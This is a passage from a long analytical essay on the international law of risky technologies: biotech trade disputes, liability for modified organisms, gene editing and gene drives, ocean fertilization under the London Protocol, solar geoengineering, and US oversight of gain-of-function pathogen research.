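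The EU wanted the panel to interpret the WTO rules in the light of the Cartagena Protocol. Under the law of treaties, an interpreter must take account of other rules that apply "in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every WTO member, and many members, including all three complainants, had not joined the Protocol. The panel thought it could still consult other treaties, as it would a dictionary, for the ordinary meaning of a word, but saw no need to here. It also declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

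A study group of the International Law Commission objected in 2006 that hardly any treaty could pass this test, because hardly any has the same members as the WTO. A looser test would require only that the countries in the dispute had joined the other treaty, and the panel left open whether that could be enough. The Protocol would have failed that test too, so under either test the exporters gained a legal advantage by staying out of the Protocol.

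The EU might have lost even if the Protocol had applied, because the Protocol also requires risk assessments and some of the European applications had been waiting far longer than the 270 days it usually allows for a decision. A developing country that keeps seed out by not answering a notification could face the same complaint from an exporting WTO member.

The exporters won, but the panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe or whether the EU could require prior approval. The EU had already restarted approvals in May 2004, when it authorized a modified sweet maize, and it kept its approval system after the ruling. In 2015 it let member states ban the growing of approved crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and more than half did. Major exporters therefore could not undo a classification they rejected, though they could force a government to apply it on time and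 to produce evidence for its bans.

### Liability returns

The parties began work on liability at their first meeting, in Kuala Lumpur in 2004. In *Liability and Redress in Biotechnology*, a background paper for that meeting, Cullet (2004) argued for strict liability, as in the Lugano Convention. Cullet thought uncertainty about the size and timing of the damage was itself a reason for strict liability, and suggested holding the permit holder liable for all damage from the organism.

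Cullet also wanted the rules to cover lost income. An organic maize farmer in Britain might lose about £500 a hectare if the farm lost its organic certificate because of modified maize from a neighbour's field, even if that maize did no environmental harm.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of relevant documents from the work of the International Law Commission* (2006) also gave the negotiators the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention and its draft principles on allocating loss. The draft principles also favoured strict liability for the operator.

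The governments nevertheless missed their 2008 deadline. *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012), written by two of Malaysia's negotiators, describes the compromise that kept the talks going. The governments would aim for a binding treaty based on an "administrative approach", with one article on civil liability and some non-binding guidelines. A smaller group then met four times. Its last meeting, in Nagoya in October 2010, nearly collapsed several times. The delegates still disagreed about whether to cover products made from modified organisms and whether to require companies to hold insurance or similar security. Canada and the United States sent observers to the talks.

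On 15 October 2010 the parties adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress. Under the Lugano Convention an injured person would have sued the operator. Under the administrative approach, a public authority deals with the operator instead:

- The operator must tell the authority about the damage, evaluate it and take reasonable steps to contain or repair it.
- The authority identifies the operator and decides what needs doing. It can do the work itself and recover the cost.
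- If damage has not happened yet but is sufficiently likely, the operator must act to prevent it.

National law determines who counts as the operator, which could be the developer, the importer, the permit holder or even the carrier.

"Damage" is defined narrowly as a harmful effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account. The effect must be significant and must be measurable or otherwise observable, against a scientific baseline where one exists. An authority judges significance from factors such as whether the change will reverse naturally within a reasonable time and whether an ecosystem has become less able to provide goods and services.

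The farmer whose weeds picked up a gene for weedkiller tolerance from a trial across the border would do worse under these rules than under the Lugano Convention. The authority could demand a clean-up only if it found a significant effect on biodiversity, such as a lasting change in the wild relatives of oilseed rape. Even then, it might struggle to enforce the demand against a company in another country. The $40,000 she spent clearing weeds and the $60,000 in cancelled orders would not count as "damage" on their own. To recover these losses, she would depend mostly on her country's ordinary law, because the treaty lets each party use its existing civil liability rules.

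The Supplementary Protocol took effect on 5 March 2018, after 40 ratifications, whereas the Lugano Convention never took effect, though it needed only three. The most likely explanation is that the newer treaty requires less of governments, since it leaves insurance, financial limits and most questions of compensation to national law. It still has only a little over 50 parties. Only parties to the Cartagena Protocol can join, which excludes the United States, Canada and Argentina.

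### Edited plants begin to leave the class

Gene editing has made the Protocol's definition harder to apply. When a breeder cuts a plant's DNA at a chosen point, the cell often makes a small change as it repairs the cut. The resulting plant may contain no DNA from another species, and a laboratory may be unable to tell it from a natural mutant.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited organisms fell under the rules for genetically modified ones, because the exemption for mutagenesis covered only methods with a long safety record. Other countries took a looser approach. Argentina had been deciding case by case since 2015 whether an edited plant counted as modified, and Brazil adopted a similar system in 2018. India exempted some edited plants in 2022.

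The EU has since changed course. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text of a regulation for plants from "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced go into a first category, which is exempt from most of the rules for modified organisms. Plants in this category can have up to roughly 20 genetic changes of specified kinds. Other edited plants go into a second category and still need approval. The table shows how this would work for oilseed rape.

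| Type of oilseed rape | Treatment in the EU |
|---|---|
| Survives a weedkiller because of a chemical mutation | Exempt from the rules for modified organisms, as it has been since 1990 |
| Survives the same weedkiller because of a small edit | Second category: risk assessment, approval and labelling |
| Produces a healthier oil because of a small edit | First category: an authority checks that the plant qualifies, and the seed carries a label |
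| Survives the weedkiller because of a gene from a bacterium | Full rules for modified organisms |

The second plant is in the stricter category because it tolerates weedkiller. The regulation bars that trait from the first category, along with the production of known insecticides. A plant's traits, as well as the technique used to make it, can now trigger the EU's stricter rules. The first two plants may carry an identical change in the same enzyme, so the old inconsistency remains for this trait.

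France's food safety agency, ANSES, criticized the proposed limit of 20 changes because a single change can matter more than many harmless ones. The European Food Safety Authority replied that the limit was meant to show whether conventional breeding could produce a similar plant, not to measure risk. That is a fair defence of the number, but it also means that plants in the first category are not necessarily safer than those in the second.

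These national laws do not change the Cartagena Protocol. An exporter could argue that the Protocol does not cover a small edit that might also occur in nature, because such an edit overcomes no natural barrier to reproduction or recombination. An importing country could reply that the breeder altered DNA directly, which traditional breeders do not do. The parties to the Protocol have not jointly settled the question, so an importing country may treat a seed as a living modified organism even if the country that bred it does not.

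### Gene drives and synthetic biology

Biologists have meanwhile designed gene-drive organisms, which easily fit the definition but could escape the consent rule. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes.

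In an idealized population, where a gene drive always copies itself and doesn't harm its carriers, an insect is free of the drive only if it inherits two normal copies of the gene. If a share *q* of all copies carry the drive, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *q*)². A drive that starts at 1% reaches 47% after six generations and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary inserted gene that gave no advantage would stay at about 1%. Real drives spread less perfectly, because some insects develop resistance to them.

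If one country approves a release and the mosquitoes then fly into neighbouring countries, the consent rule does not apply, because nobody shipped them there. Article 17, which covers unintentional movements, requires the first country to notify and consult its neighbours if it knows that a release may lead to a cross-border movement likely to have significant adverse effects. The neighbours have no right to refuse, and the government that wants the release judges whether the effects are likely to be significant. These duties resemble those in the International Law Commission's articles.

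Campaign groups have asked for a moratorium on gene drives. In 2018 the parties to the biodiversity convention instead called on governments to consider releases only after a case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, with the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that might be affected. In 2024 the Protocol's parties welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks.

Synthetic biology is a looser term for designing or redesigning living things and their parts. An expert report published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) records the view that organisms from its current uses are similar to LMOs as the Protocol defines them. If so, the existing rules already cover most of them. Governments have mainly argued about how to monitor new developments, and in 2022 they set up a process to scan for and assess them. In *COP16*, written for the campaign group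 Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the next decision "disappointingly hollow" because it did not explicitly continue that process.

Conservationists were also divided. In Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), who include governments and campaign groups, voted narrowly against a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. They adopted a policy for judging such uses of synthetic biology case by case. The vote does not bind states.

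Governments met in Nairobi to prepare for the next biodiversity conference and produced recommendations on synthetic biology and on the review of the Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft decision on synthetic biology contained a plan for training, technology transfer and knowledge sharing. Delegates had not agreed whether to "adopt" the plan or only "take note" of it, or whether to call it voluntary.

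The conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Delegates adopted eight decisions under the Cartagena Protocol on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). By the end of the month they had also adopted decisions on synthetic biology and LMO risk assessment, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Neither subject was prominent. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that much of the discussion was about how to pay for protecting nature in developing countries.

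## 2007 to 2026: ocean fertilization under the London Protocol

Governments wrote the Cartagena Protocol specifically for modified organisms, but when a company planned to add iron to the Pacific in 2007, they used two existing treaties on dumping waste at sea. Within 18 months they agreed to allow such projects only for research, though that agreement is not legally binding. They adopted a binding version in 2013, but only nine states have accepted it, and it needs 38 to take effect.

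The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996 both regulate dumping at sea. The Protocol is stricter, and its parties want it to replace the Convention eventually. It forbids all dumping except of listed materials, such as dredged mud and fish waste, and even these need a permit. The parties to both treaties meet together every year at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Some countries, including the United States, belong only to the Convention.

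### A company's plan for the Pacific

Microscopic algae called phytoplankton take in carbon dioxide as they grow. In roughly a third of the ocean, mainly the Southern Ocean and parts of the Pacific, they have plenty of other nutrients but too little iron, so adding a small amount of iron can set off a large bloom. Animals eat much of the bloom and release its carbon near the surface, but some dead material sinks, and carbon that reaches the deep sea can stay there for centuries. By 2007 scientists had added iron to the ocean in about a dozen small experiments.

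Blooms can also do damage. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* mentions harmful algae, loss of oxygen and disrupted food webs. A bloom uses up other nutrients too, which may leave less for plankton and fish elsewhere.

Planktos, a Californian company, wanted to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over 10,000 square kilometres of sea west of the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. The US Environmental Protection Agency warned that the project might need a permit under American dumping law. Planktos replied that it would use a ship that did not fly the US flag.

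In June 2007 the scientists who advise the parties to the two London treaties issued a statement of concern, saying that too little was known about the effects of iron fertilization to justify large-scale operations. The governments endorsed the statement that November, declared that the subject fell within their treaties, and urged each other to use the "utmost caution" with large projects. This settled which group of governments would deal with the question but created no new duty. Planktos gave up in February 2008 because it could not raise enough money, so it is unknown whether a government would have stopped its ship.

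### Dumping or placement

A treaty on dumping does not obviously cover iron used to fertilize the ocean. Both London treaties define dumping as deliberate disposal at sea, and a company that buys iron to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of it. The treaties also exempt the "placement" of matter for a purpose other than mere disposal, so an engineer can sink concrete blocks to build an artificial reef.

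However, the exemption applies only if the placement is not contrary to the aims of the treaty, which are to protect the sea from pollution. Under the Protocol, pollution includes putting matter into the sea when this is likely to harm marine life. The parties can treat a placement that fails this condition as dumping. Iron sulphate, the usual fertilizer, is not on the Protocol's permitted list, so a government could not issue a dumping permit for it.

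In resolution LC-LP.1, adopted in October 2008, the parties applied this reasoning to all ocean fertilization. They agreed that legitimate scientific research counts as placement and may go ahead after a case-by-case assessment. Given what was known at the time, they considered any other fertilization contrary to the aims of the treaties and said that governments should not allow it.

A company's lawyer could object that losing an exemption does not turn fertilization into disposal, because the company never meant to dispose of anything. The parties answer that they wrote the treaties and can agree on what the treaties mean. This is a strong answer among governments that agreed to that reading, but a court would not have to accept every detail of a non-binding resolution.

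The resolution defines ocean fertilization as any human activity with the "principal intention" of stimulating plant growth in the sea, excluding ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs. The definition therefore depends on the operator's purpose. Fertilizer washing off farmland adds a great deal of nitrogen to coastal waters, but the definition does not cover it because farmers do not intend to feed plankton.

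The parties to the biodiversity convention had already made a stricter request in May 2008, asking governments to prevent ocean fertilization until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system of control. They exempted only small, non-commercial studies in coastal waters. An expert group at UNESCO's oceanographic commission called the coastal limit arbitrary and counterproductive, since most iron-poor water is far from land.

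### LOHAFEX sails into the dispute

In January 2009 an Indian and German team left Cape Town on the research ship *Polarstern* for an experiment called LOHAFEX. They planned to add about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate, containing some four tonnes of iron, to 300 square kilometres of the South Atlantic. The experiment could count as legitimate research under the London resolution, but the biodiversity decision appeared to forbid it because the site was in the open ocean.

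Campaigners protested, and Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The research ministry suspended it when the ship was already at sea, ordered scientific and legal reviews, and let the scientists go ahead about two weeks later. The governments had promised an assessment framework in 2008 but had not yet written it, so the German ministries had to improvise.

The team chose a rotating body of water that would keep the iron together. They added two tonnes of iron at the start and two more about three weeks later. Mixed through the top 70 metres, each dose came to roughly a quarter of a gram of iron per Olympic swimming pool of water. They followed the fertilized patch for 39 days and compared it with the surrounding water.

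Chlorophyll, a measure of phytoplankton, doubled in the fertilized patch. But the water contained little silicon, which diatoms need to build their heavy shells, so other algae grew instead and small crustaceans ate them. About as much carbon sank inside the patch as outside it. In a 2004 experiment, also in the Southern Ocean, diatoms had flourished and at least half of the bloom sank below 1,000 metres. Fertilization evidently sinks carbon in only some waters, so a company that sells carbon credits based on the size of a bloom could be counting carbon that never left the surface.

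### The test of legitimate research

The parties adopted their assessment framework in October 2010. Suppose a university wants to repeat LOHAFEX in the North Pacific. Its government would first make an initial assessment, asking whether the project is ocean fertilization at all and whether it is properly scientific. The project has to pass four tests:

- It must be designed to answer a question that adds to scientific knowledge, with suitable methods.
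- Economic interests must not influence it, and nobody may make a financial gain directly from the experiment or its outcomes.
- Other scientists must review it at appropriate stages.
- The team must commit itself to publishing the results and making the data public.

A project that fails goes no further. Projects of every size must be assessed, although assessing a small one requires less information.

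The university would then write an environmental assessment in six parts. The assessment would set out what might go wrong, describe the site, and estimate where the iron will travel and at what concentration. It would also estimate the effects on marine life, combine these findings into an overall account of the risk and its uncertainties, and explain how the university would limit the harm. If currents might carry the bloom toward another country's fishing grounds, for instance, the team could choose a different eddy or stop after the first dose.

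Finally, the government decides whether the project is legitimate research that is not contrary to the treaties' aims. It has to consult countries that the experiment might affect. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptably high, it should reject the proposal or ask for changes. After the experiment, the monitoring results go into later assessments.

The framework gives governments a repeatable procedure, which they lacked during LOHAFEX. It does not create an international committee with power over the decision, like the one that reviews smallpox research for WHO. The government that decides may also be paying for the experiment.

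### Iron off Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 a company owned by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, five times the amount used in LOHAFEX. Russ George, who had run Planktos, was the project's chief scientist. The villagers hoped that more plankton would feed more salmon, and that carbon credits would help repay the money they had borrowed.

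The 2008 definition covered the project because it was meant to stimulate plankton, even though salmon were a main reason for it. Canada belonged to both London treaties and had its own law on disposal at sea. The Canadian government said it had not given permission, and opened an investigation. That November the parties to the treaties expressed grave concern.

Supporters later credited the iron with good salmon catches in 2013. But salmon numbers vary a lot from year to year, and there was no comparable untreated population, so nobody could show that the iron was responsible.

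The public learned about the Haida Gwaii release three months after it happened. A binding treaty might have made the government's position clearer and the penalties more certain, but it would not have made one ship easier to find in the open ocean. The project still strengthened the case for binding rules, which Australia, Nigeria and South Korea proposed the following year.

### What the 2013 amendment would do

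The parties to the Protocol adopted the amendment on 18 October 2013. It creates separate rules for placing matter in the sea instead of relying on the argument about dumping. The London Protocol's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate intervention to manipulate natural processes in the sea, for example to counteract climate change. The definition covers only interventions that could have harmful effects, especially widespread, long-lasting or severe ones.

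This general criterion is broad, since a potential for harm is enough. But meeting the definition does not create any duty. Under the new article 6bis, governments must prohibit an activity only if Annex 4 lists it and does not say that they may permit it. The parties can add an activity to the list only if it meets the general criterion.

Ocean fertilization is the only entry so far. Governments may permit fertilization that an assessment finds to be legitimate scientific research, and must forbid the rest.

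The Sabin Center's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains that article 6bis covers only the activities named in Annex 4, so a company with a new technique can operate outside the article until the parties list it. The Protocol's older annex on dumping, by contrast, lists what is permitted, and any material missing from it is banned. IMO's description of Annex 4 as a "positive list" of permitted methods is therefore misleading.

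| Project | Under the 2008 resolution and later statements | With the 2013 amendment in force |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists add iron from a ship | Allowed after an assessment | Allowed with a permit |
| A company adds iron from a ship to sell carbon credits | Governments should not allow it | Banned |
| A company adds alkaline powder from a ship to sell carbon credits | Governments should put it off | Outside article 6bis unless the parties list it |
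| A factory on land releases alkaline water through a pipe | Outside the dumping rules | Outside article 6bis, because the pipe is not a structure at sea |

Germany did make a permitted list when it wrote the amendment into its own law. It prohibits all marine geoengineering except fertilization for research, according to the *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the commission through which governments protect the north-east Atlantic. A German scientist who wants to test another technique at sea has to wait for the law to change, and the government is now revising it to allow more kinds of research. A technique can therefore be banned in Germany but free internationally under the same treaty text, solely because lawmakers used the list differently.

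Annex 5 is a general framework for assessing anything the parties list, while the 2010 framework remains specific to ocean fertilization. Most of the steps are similar, but three provisions of Annex 5 deserve attention.

The first is that an applicant has to show before starting that it can pay for the whole programme, including any monitoring and emergency measures the permit requires. This guards against a company running out of funds halfway through and leaving the site unmonitored.

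Under Annex 5, the government should also notify countries that might be affected and seek the consent of all countries with jurisdiction or interests in the region. This goes further than the International Law Commission's articles, which entitle a neighbour only to notice and consultation. But because the wording is "should", a country that refuses consent does not clearly have a veto.

The last is a strict rule that the government must not consider the project further if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects. Under the Cartagena Protocol, by contrast, an importing country may refuse an organism because of uncertainty but does not have to. Applied literally, the rule in Annex 5 could block the experiments scientists need most, those done at sea to discover effects they cannot predict. A government can avoid this by approving a test small enough that its effects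 are predictable, then using the results to assess a larger one.

### Twenty-nine acceptances short

An amendment to the Protocol's articles takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, and only for the parties that have accepted it. OSPAR counted 56 parties on 5 November 2025, which means 38 must accept. Nine had done so (Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom), so 29 more were needed. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) used a count of 55 parties, which would require 37 acceptances.

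The United Kingdom was the first country to accept the amendment, in June 2016. Only six countries had accepted it by October 2024, according to the Sabin Center's *Upcoming Developments in International Governance of Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2024), and three more followed within about a year. The amendment would take effect around 2035 if three countries a year kept accepting it, but not until the 2060s at the average pace since 2013.

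The number of acceptances needed also rises by two for every three countries that join the Protocol. In 2025 the parties agreed on a plan to attract more members and more acceptances, but new members will help the amendment only if most of them also accept it.

The amendment procedure is a large part of the problem, because articles are much harder to change than annexes. In 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide stored under the seabed to the list of materials that may be dumped. The change took effect about 100 days later, because annex changes bind every party that does not object in time. In 2009 the parties amended an article to let countries export carbon dioxide for such storage. Dixon reports that only 15 countries had accepted that amendment 16 years later.

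In 2019 the parties avoided the delay by letting countries apply the export amendment provisionally, and twelve have declared that they will. These countries had a practical reason to hurry, since some want to send their carbon dioxide to Norway. Most governments have not bound themselves to restrict ocean fertilization, probably because they would gain much less from doing so, particularly if nobody is proposing it in their waters and the 2008 resolution already discourages it.

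In the meantime, the 2008 and 2010 resolutions apply. They are not binding, but they cover parties to either treaty, including the United States. The United States would have to join the Protocol before it could accept the amendment, which would be binding. A company could also try to avoid the amendment by loading its iron in a country outside the Protocol and using a ship registered there, much as Planktos proposed to do to avoid American law.

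### New techniques overtake the list

Most companies have moved away from iron fertilization. Scientists and investors are now more interested in ocean alkalinity enhancement, which adds alkaline material so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide, and in growing seaweed and sinking it. OSPAR reports that more than 50 start-ups were working on using the sea to remove carbon dioxide by 2025, about twice as many as in 2020.

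In October 2022 the London parties named four techniques for priority evaluation. Two are alkalinity enhancement and the sinking of plant material. The other two would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, one with reflective material on the sea surface and the other by spraying salt particles to brighten clouds. A year later, in a statement published by the IMO, the parties said that all four could have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and that activities other than legitimate research "should be deferred".

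Companies and scientists have gone to sea under a mixture of national permits:

- Running Tide released kelp seedlings on biodegradable buoys under a four-year permit from Iceland, and stopped in 2024.
- Planetary Technologies tested alkalinity enhancement in Cornwall, England, through existing wastewater pipes. After public concern, it withdrew its proposal for a second trial until it could give the regulator more information.
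- SeaGen obtained a 49-year lease on 500 square kilometres of Antigua's waters to test robots that sink seaweed.
- The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution released about 65,000 litres of sodium hydroxide in the Gulf of Maine in August 2025, under a permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The Cornish trial shows a limit of using a dumping treaty to regulate marine geoengineering. The London Protocol's rules cover ships, aircraft and structures at sea, so article 6bis would not apply to alkaline material released from a pipe on land, even if the parties listed the technique. OSPAR expects that some operators may add the material to rivers instead, and releasing it from land or into rivers could affect seawater chemistry in much the same way as releasing it at sea.

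Delegates to the autumn 2025 meeting in London spent more time on marine geoengineering than on any other subject, according to Dixon. They worried that many private projects had no permits and did not share their results. They could not just add the new techniques to Annex 4, because they disagreed about whether they could amend an amendment that is not yet in force. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, they asked a working group to draft a resolution on how the two treaties apply and to suggest how to list the new techniques. The treaties' scientific advisers are drafting assessment frameworks for three of these techniques, and the working group has to clarify how governments should apply those frameworks.

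The group also has to interpret the rule against financial gain. Suppose a company spends $3 million on a trial and sells credits at $300 each for the 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide it says it removed. The $300,000 covers a tenth of its costs, so it can argue that it gained nothing. But the company is paid according to its own measurement, so it has a reason to overestimate how much it removed. A strict reading would exclude this trial and many others, because most of these businesses rely on selling credits, often in advance. A loose reading would let a company sell credits year after year by calling each release an experiment.

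The working group was due to report to the next meeting, in October 2026. Debate over what to allow has since continued outside the treaty. On 8 November 2026 HOME Alliance (2026), a campaign against geoengineering, called on governments to keep marine credits out of carbon markets and to uphold what it regards as a de facto moratorium under the biodiversity convention. Ten days later a panel presented plans for an ocean study in 2027 and for a route to carbon removal "beyond research" under the London Protocol, as announced in the Climate Emergency Forum's *Climate Restoration* (2026). The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) instead proposes a new authority under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

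### Did the rules hold back research?

Scientists ran about a dozen iron experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, and none in the 15 years after LOHAFEX. Some oceanographers blame the rules and the publicity around them. A funding agency that saw the German government halt a ship at sea had good reason to fund less controversial work. These oceanographers argue that governments therefore still lack the evidence they demanded in 2008. The need for evidence has also grown. *Geoengineering*, a chapter of the United Nations' ocean assessment, cites scenarios consistent with the Paris climate agreement in which people remove 7 to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, compared with about 2 billion now.

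Defenders of the rules reply that the London parties never banned research. The parties exempted it in 2008, wrote an approval procedure for it in 2010, and in 2025 endorsed the view that more legitimate research was needed. LOHAFEX had given funders a scientific reason to lose interest, since so little carbon sank. Scientists later tested other techniques at sea under the same treaties, and local opposition rather than the London rules stopped the second trial in Cornwall.

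The dates alone don't show which of these explanations is right. The biodiversity decision's restriction of experiments to coastal waters is the easiest part to criticize, because it excluded the places where an iron experiment would be most useful. The London framework is harder to blame for a lack of experiments, because it gives scientists an official answer to protesters who call their work illegal. But it requires a lot of paperwork and consultation, which a national laboratory can manage more easily than a small university team.

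The rules may also have deterred the wrong people. Scientists who depend on public funding and their reputations took notice of the non-binding resolutions, while the Haida Gwaii project bypassed the framework and released far more iron than LOHAFEX. Webb (2026), in *New National Academies of Sciences' Report on Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal*, finds that a new report by the US National Academies supports reforming the governance of this research.

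### Solar geoengineering has no such treaty

The most discussed way to cool the planet is spraying reflective particles from aircraft into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, notes that this could alter rainfall, disrupt monsoons and damage the ozone layer. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would jump. These effects could be at least as serious as those of ocean fertilization, but no treaty deals specifically with the technique.

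When Planktos announced its plan, the London parties already had annual meetings, scientific advisers and a ban on dumping. Governments concerned about stratospheric spraying first have to agree on who should discuss it. They have tried to do so twice at the UN Environment Assembly, where all UN members meet to set environmental policy.

In March 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN Environment Programme assess geoengineering and the options for governing it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed this, and the sponsors withdrew the resolution. In February 2024 Switzerland made a narrower proposal to gather expertise on solar geoengineering. African countries resisted because they wanted an agreement against using the technology and feared that more study would make it respectable. Switzerland withdrew that resolution too.

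In 2010, the biodiversity convention's parties invited governments to ensure that, apart from small research studies, no climate-related geoengineering takes place without a global system of control. HOME Alliance calls this a "de facto moratorium", which fairly describes the political message, but the invitation is not a legal ban, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

Sulyok argues that the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders already fills part of the gap. On the strictest reading, states would have to give up a technology that could not be used without causing such harm. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) likewise reports that researchers concluded international law weighs against using solar geoengineering. These arguments are plausible for large-scale spraying but less helpful for a small test, which might release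 too little material to harm anyone. Sulyok acknowledges that no court has yet found a breach of the duty without material harm.

Researchers have abandoned outdoor tests even without treaty rules to restrict them. Sulyok mentions a British project that ended over a conflict of interest and a Harvard experiment that ended after disagreements about how to oversee it. The lack of rules may have made research harder, since neither team could point to an international standard that it had met.

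Because ships would spray the salt for cloud brightening at sea, the parties to the London Protocol are still considering whether to regulate it. They may therefore have rules for a ship that brightens clouds over one stretch of ocean before governments have agreed on any rules for aircraft that could cool the whole planet.

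## 2011 to 2026: experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Public agencies pay for much of the research on dangerous pathogens, so they can restrict experiments by refusing to fund them, without a treaty or a new law. NIH, the US medical research agency, first did this with its 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA. Governments couldn't restrain Planktos this way because it hoped to pay for its iron by selling carbon credits, so they had to turn to dumping law.

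Since 2012 the United States has used the same power over part of gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Most of this research is uncontroversial, but the disputed part makes a pathogen deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat. US officials have rewritten the criteria for which experiments are covered five times. Under the latest version, released on 28 July 2026, the government bans federal funding for the covered experiments.

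### Two bird flu studies

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), about 60% of people with known infections died, compared with roughly 1% for COVID-19 in the United States. The H5N1 figure may be too high, because doctors can miss mild cases. The virus does not spread easily from person to person, and nearly everyone who caught it had been in contact with animals.

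In 2011 two teams with NIH funding reported producing versions of H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and which natural changes health officials should watch for.

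Both teams had submitted papers to journals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before asked scientists to hold back results. In January 2012 almost 40 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but the pause lasted a year.

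The board changed its mind in March 2012. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than some members had assumed, and officials had found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by June.

The influenza researchers paused later in the process than the biologists of 1974, who had postponed the worrying experiments. By 2012 two laboratories already had the modified viruses, so the pause affected only follow-up work.

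### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export. EU rules require a licence to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses, or the technology for making them, from the EU. Those goods included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, and Fouchier wanted to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied for a licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012.

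Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to establish that scientists did not need permission to publish. The rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that neither exemption applied. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

Unlike a funding rule, an export rule covers scientists regardless of who pays them. But it applies only when someone wants to send the results abroad. By then the experiment is over, and any laboratory accident could already have happened.

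### How the US trigger changed

| Date | What brought an experiment under the rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | One of 15 named agents, one of seven named kinds of experiment, and a judgment that someone could directly misuse the results | A plan to reduce the risk, or loss of funding |
| October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals by the respiratory route | No new federal money during a review of the risks |
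| December 2017 | Work expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by the US health department before funding |
| May 2024 (never took effect) | Listed experiments on a much longer list of agents, or work expected to make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic | Review by the university and the funder, with a further review for the pandemic pathogens |
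| May 2025 | Work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, with possible significant consequences for society | Suspension of funding until a new policy |
| July 2026 | Work with any harmful biological agent that has one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society | Ban on federal funding |

The 2012 policy relied on two lists, one of agents and one of experiments. H5N1 was on the list of agents, but the coronavirus that causes SARS was not. A scientist could therefore make that coronavirus more transmissible without triggering the policy. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued two more documents on research with certain pathogens in February 2013, a month after the influenza researchers ended their pause.

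In 2014, accidents at government laboratories and the discovery of the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland revived the debate. That October the White House stopped new funding for selected work on three kinds of virus and asked for a study of the risks and benefits. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the funding pause covered.

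### Two estimates of the risk

Two months into the funding pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the harm an accident might cause. They used records from US laboratories with the second-highest level of containment, where workers had caught about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They assumed a 5% to 60% chance that one worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic.

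| Step | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory per year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory per year | 0.01% | 0.12% |

Lipsitch and Inglesby rounded the resulting chance of a pandemic to between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the work. They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The virus would kill 1.4 billion if it infected a third of seven billion people and killed 60% of them. With a 0.1% chance of a pandemic, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

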